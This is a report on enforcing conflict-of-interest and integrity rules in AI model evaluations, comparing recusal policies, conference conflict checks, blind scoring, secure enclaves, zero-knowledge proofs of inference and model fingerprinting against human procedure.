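Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, which is dangerous for recusal rules. Suppose a rule forbids grading by anyone whose declared shares exceed zero, and a new grader has no declaration on file. The missing value causes an error, so Cedar ignores the rule, and a general permission for staff lets the new grader in. A safer rule permits only people whose declared shares equal zero. A missing declaration then disables the permission, and Cedar refuses access by default. Cedar's validator checks that rules refer only to fields in its list of data types, but that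 list may wrongly specify that every grader has a declaration.

### Conflict detection at conferences

Academic conferences use automatic conflict checks on a large scale because they have to match thousands of papers with reviewers who aren't the authors' colleagues. Many AI conferences use the website OpenReview, where authors and reviewers keep a profile of their employers, advisers and collaborators. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, asks for institutional ties covering at least three years. Under AUAI's *Conflicts of Interest*, the rules of an association for research on uncertainty in AI, reviewers can't see an author's submissions if both have entered the same institution's internet domain as a conflict.

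Organisers can also write their own conflict test. OpenReview's guide *how to create your own conflict policy* implements it as a short Python function that collects each person's email addresses, domains, relations and publications. An evaluator could quite easily adapt the function to also collect each person's shareholdings and contributions to models.

Email domains are a crude measure of conflicts of interest because two employees of a huge company share one even if they have never met, while close friends at different universities do not. People can also invent an identity. In each of 94 known cases of fake reviewer profiles, someone had confirmed the profile's email address through a message from OpenReview. This showed that someone controlled the address, but not who that person was.

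OpenReview does not appear to have published how many conflicts its software misses or wrongly reports. An organisation could measure its own miss rate by having people investigate a random sample of the pairings that the software cleared. If 300 investigations found no conflicts, the miss rate would probably be below 1 per cent, because a 1 per cent rate would produce that result only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A conference can collect 300 pairings in a day, but an evaluator with twelve graders might need years. The investigators could also overlook a well-hidden interest.

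Conferences and evaluators also need different rules on late declarations. Microsoft's *Manage Conflicts*, a guide to its conference software, recommends that organisers stop people from editing their domains, so that a late change doesn't invalidate the assignment of reviewers. That is sensible when thousands of assignments depend on one another. In an AI evaluation, the same rule would prevent a grader from reporting a new conflict, so the software should accept the change and suspend the grader's access.

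### Restricted access and blind scoring

METR already has the controls needed to enforce a recusal. When a developer gives it access to a non-public model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and makes a secret copy of its evaluation code. Only researchers assigned to that evaluation can generate or read the model's answers. METR designed these controls to protect developers' secrets, but they would work equally well for conflicts of interest, since removing a recused grader from the project would immediately end their access. METR also logs slips and near misses but doesn't publish figures from the log, so outsiders can't tell how often the controls fail.

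Software can also hide from a scorer which model produced the answers. Liquid AI's *Evaluation Methodology* describes how the company, which builds its own models, does this in a testing system called Pipette. A program called the collector receives the answers together with details of the model and device. It removes those details before passing the answers to a separate scoring program, and restores them once the scores arrive.

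The Pipette scorer is a fixed program that gives the same answer the same mark every time, whichever model wrote it. Hiding the model's name from the scorer still helps, because nobody can then add a special case that favours the company's own model. It would help less with an AI grader, which can recognise a familiar style, as the experiment with doctors' questions found. The people who run the collector know every model's identity and could alter the results after scoring. Liquid AI's public charts show only the latest approved result, so people still decide which results readers see.

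### Secure hardware

A signed evaluation record lists the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, plus the settings and the score. An ordinary signature exposes later changes to the record, but a dishonest evaluator can still sign a false one.

Secure hardware makes the signature depend on what the computer did. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip uses this key to sign the hashes of the software it has loaded, which produces a statement called an attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this for a complete evaluation:

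1. The enclave starts from a published set of software, creates an encryption key and issues an attestation that covers both.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. It signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, test code and questions, and publishes the record in a transparency log.

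Customers can later ask for evidence that the model they are using has the same hash as the tested model. In the dispute over o3, such evidence could have settled whether OpenAI had released the version it tested.

The prototype was slow because its enclaves could use only ordinary processors, not the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B at 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a test with 512,000 tokens would take more than three days. The same model without compression ran at 202 tokens per second on a GPU. The uncompressed model also scored 58.9 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 51.4 per cent for the compressed version in the enclave, so the enclave certified the score of a weaker model.

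Newer GPUs have their own enclaves. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test of a Google model in which neither side saw the other's secrets. An earlier trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute had used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software both trials used.

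*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit AI auditing institute, used harmful requests that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts. The enclave ran code only after both sides had approved it. Either side could hide part of its code if that part used only approved functions, none of which could send data out.

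The pilot didn't fully meet this standard. AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open functions would have taken too much work. Google's overlapping roles are a bigger problem for a conflict-of-interest rule. An enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against its users, but Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Renting the enclave from a different cloud company would separate these roles, though Google would then have to trust that company with its encrypted model.

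"Double-blind" also has a narrower meaning here than in a drug trial. AVERI's staff knew whose model they were grading, so the method did not address conflicts of interest from any friends they might have had at Google or shares they might have owned in it. The parties can also choose whether one or both of them receive the result. An evaluator should insist on receiving it, because otherwise only the builder could learn of a bad score.

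The extra computing may be the smallest burden. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 figure from the chip maker NVIDIA that puts it at less than 5 per cent, and say that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing does. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of researchers who work on verifying AI systems, notes that current secure hardware typically doesn't suit the most powerful models, because their weights need several terabytes of memory. The hardware also gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

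### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show which model produced an answer without relying on a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then runs the model on a prompt and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a developer that used a different model would have almost no chance of passing.

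Until recently such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. It proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a common AI chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove the same number of tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

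This is fast enough for a real test. Suppose an evaluation has 500 questions, each of which takes up 1,024 tokens. Producing the proofs would take

500 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 4,650 seconds,

or about 78 minutes on one chip, after a one-time preparation of 39 minutes. The proofs would fill 9.4 gigabytes, and checking them at 17 seconds each would take about two hours and 20 minutes.

FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time, which rules out most tests of AI agents, and it doesn't cover answers that involve random choice. It also proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, and that version may not match the model customers use. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that this version picks a different next token from the original in 6.8 or 9.4 per cent of cases, depending on the text.

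Solberg's own system, Sable, accepts up to 16,384 tokens and covers random choice. Its whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from the original in 13.7 per cent of cases. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so 500 questions of that length would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one chip. Unlike FlashProve, Sable doesn't hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

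If an evaluator tests the whole-number version and the developer sells the original, the proof is accurate but applies to a slightly different product. The developer could instead sell the version it can prove, with some loss of quality. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by proving answers from the software that companies normally use to run their models, including the random choice. Checking one of these proofs takes about 10 milliseconds.

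| System | Model | Reported cost | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues, enclave on ordinary processors | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a GPU | Compressed model |
| Trask and colleagues, GPU enclave | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not public | Under 5 per cent extra computing, by NVIDIA's figure | Google helps verify the result |
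| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | Gradually reveals the weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model | 1,024 tokens, no random choice |

An enclave is better for a withheld test because it can keep the questions secret from the developer and calculate the score inside. A developer that produces a zero-knowledge proof has to run the prompt itself, so it learns the questions. A proof is better for a public test, since readers can mark the proven answers themselves and don't have to trust a chip maker.

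Methods that need less computation can detect a swapped model afterwards. *TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 4 megabytes for the 500-question test. In its experiments, it detected changes to the model, prompt and numerical precision without error, though a deliberate attacker might still evade it. The checker needs the model's weights, so the method would mostly help with open models or evaluators inside a company.

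None of these methods shows that the developer chose a fair test or tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. A developer could also produce proofs for ten runs and publish only the best one, unless it had to register each run in advance.

### Software and human procedure compared

| Breach | Human procedure | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Builder opens withheld questions | Somebody has to notice | Blocks it, unless a copy exists elsewhere |
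| Grader helped to build the model | Grader or a colleague has to mention it | Blocks it if the contribution log is complete |
| Grader hides shares | Colleagues or spot checks may reveal them | Finds them only with access to a shareholder register |
| Grader hides job talks or a friendship | Colleagues may know | Usually has no record to check |
| Somebody changes a score after testing | A reviewer has to repeat the marking | Detects it from the signature |
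| Builder submits a special version for testing | Hard to notice from the answers | Detects it by comparing the tested model with the one on sale |
| Tester makes too little effort | A skilled second tester may find more | Records the settings, but can't judge the effort |
| Manager puts pressure on a grader | A colleague or supervisor can step in | No protection |

Software enforces these policies better than people do when a breach leaves a complete record, as when somebody opens a file or replaces a model, but people are better when the evidence is a conversation or a relationship. Because the cost of software varies enormously, an evaluator should restrict access to files, with tools it probably already owns, long before it spends money on enclaves or proofs.

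### Where machine checking fails

Carmen's shares are an example of a missing input, and contribution logs can also have gaps. A scientist may have designed a model without ever changing a line of its code. An engineer can work through a colleague's account, or have an AI agent write the code so that the log names only the agent. The program would also wrongly exclude someone who had only corrected a spelling mistake in the model's code. A grader whom the software rejects should therefore be able to appeal to a person.

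Somebody has to run the system, if only to add new staff and correct mistakes. An administrator could delete a name from the list of contributors, let that person grade, and restore the name a week later. Requiring two administrators for every change makes this harder, as does sending the log to an outside organisation that neither controls. Enclaves limit the problem further, because engineers can remove remote logins from the software inside and anyone can check the hash of the modified software. But a company that both builds the model and runs the checking service still has more control than an independent grader should accept.

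The program above cannot detect pressure on a grader, because a signature is equally valid whether the grader agreed with the report or gave in after repeated phone calls. It also cannot detect pressure between organisations, because a developer that allows four days for a four-week job breaks none of its rules. Requiring a second signature helps a little, because the developer or manager then has to persuade two people.

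Some rules are hard to word exactly enough for a program to test. ACL Rolling Review's *Declaring A Conflict Of Interest* (2022) quotes a policy for language researchers that lists five grounds for a conflict. A program can test the first four, such as having written a paper with the author in the past five years, but not the fifth, "any other circumstances that could cause a bias". Apollo Research uses the phrase "financial interest" without defining it, so a programmer would have to decide what it covers.

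Having to make those decisions is partly an advantage, because the evaluator makes them before anyone has a stake in the answer. But an exact rule also shows people how to stay just inside it. A grader who left the developer 366 days ago passes the test but may still have lunch with the model team every week. Evaluators can address this by letting the program answer "refer" as well as yes or no, which sends the case to a person outside the project. The program could give that answer for anyone who left the developer within the past two years, and for any declaration containing a sentence it can't classify.
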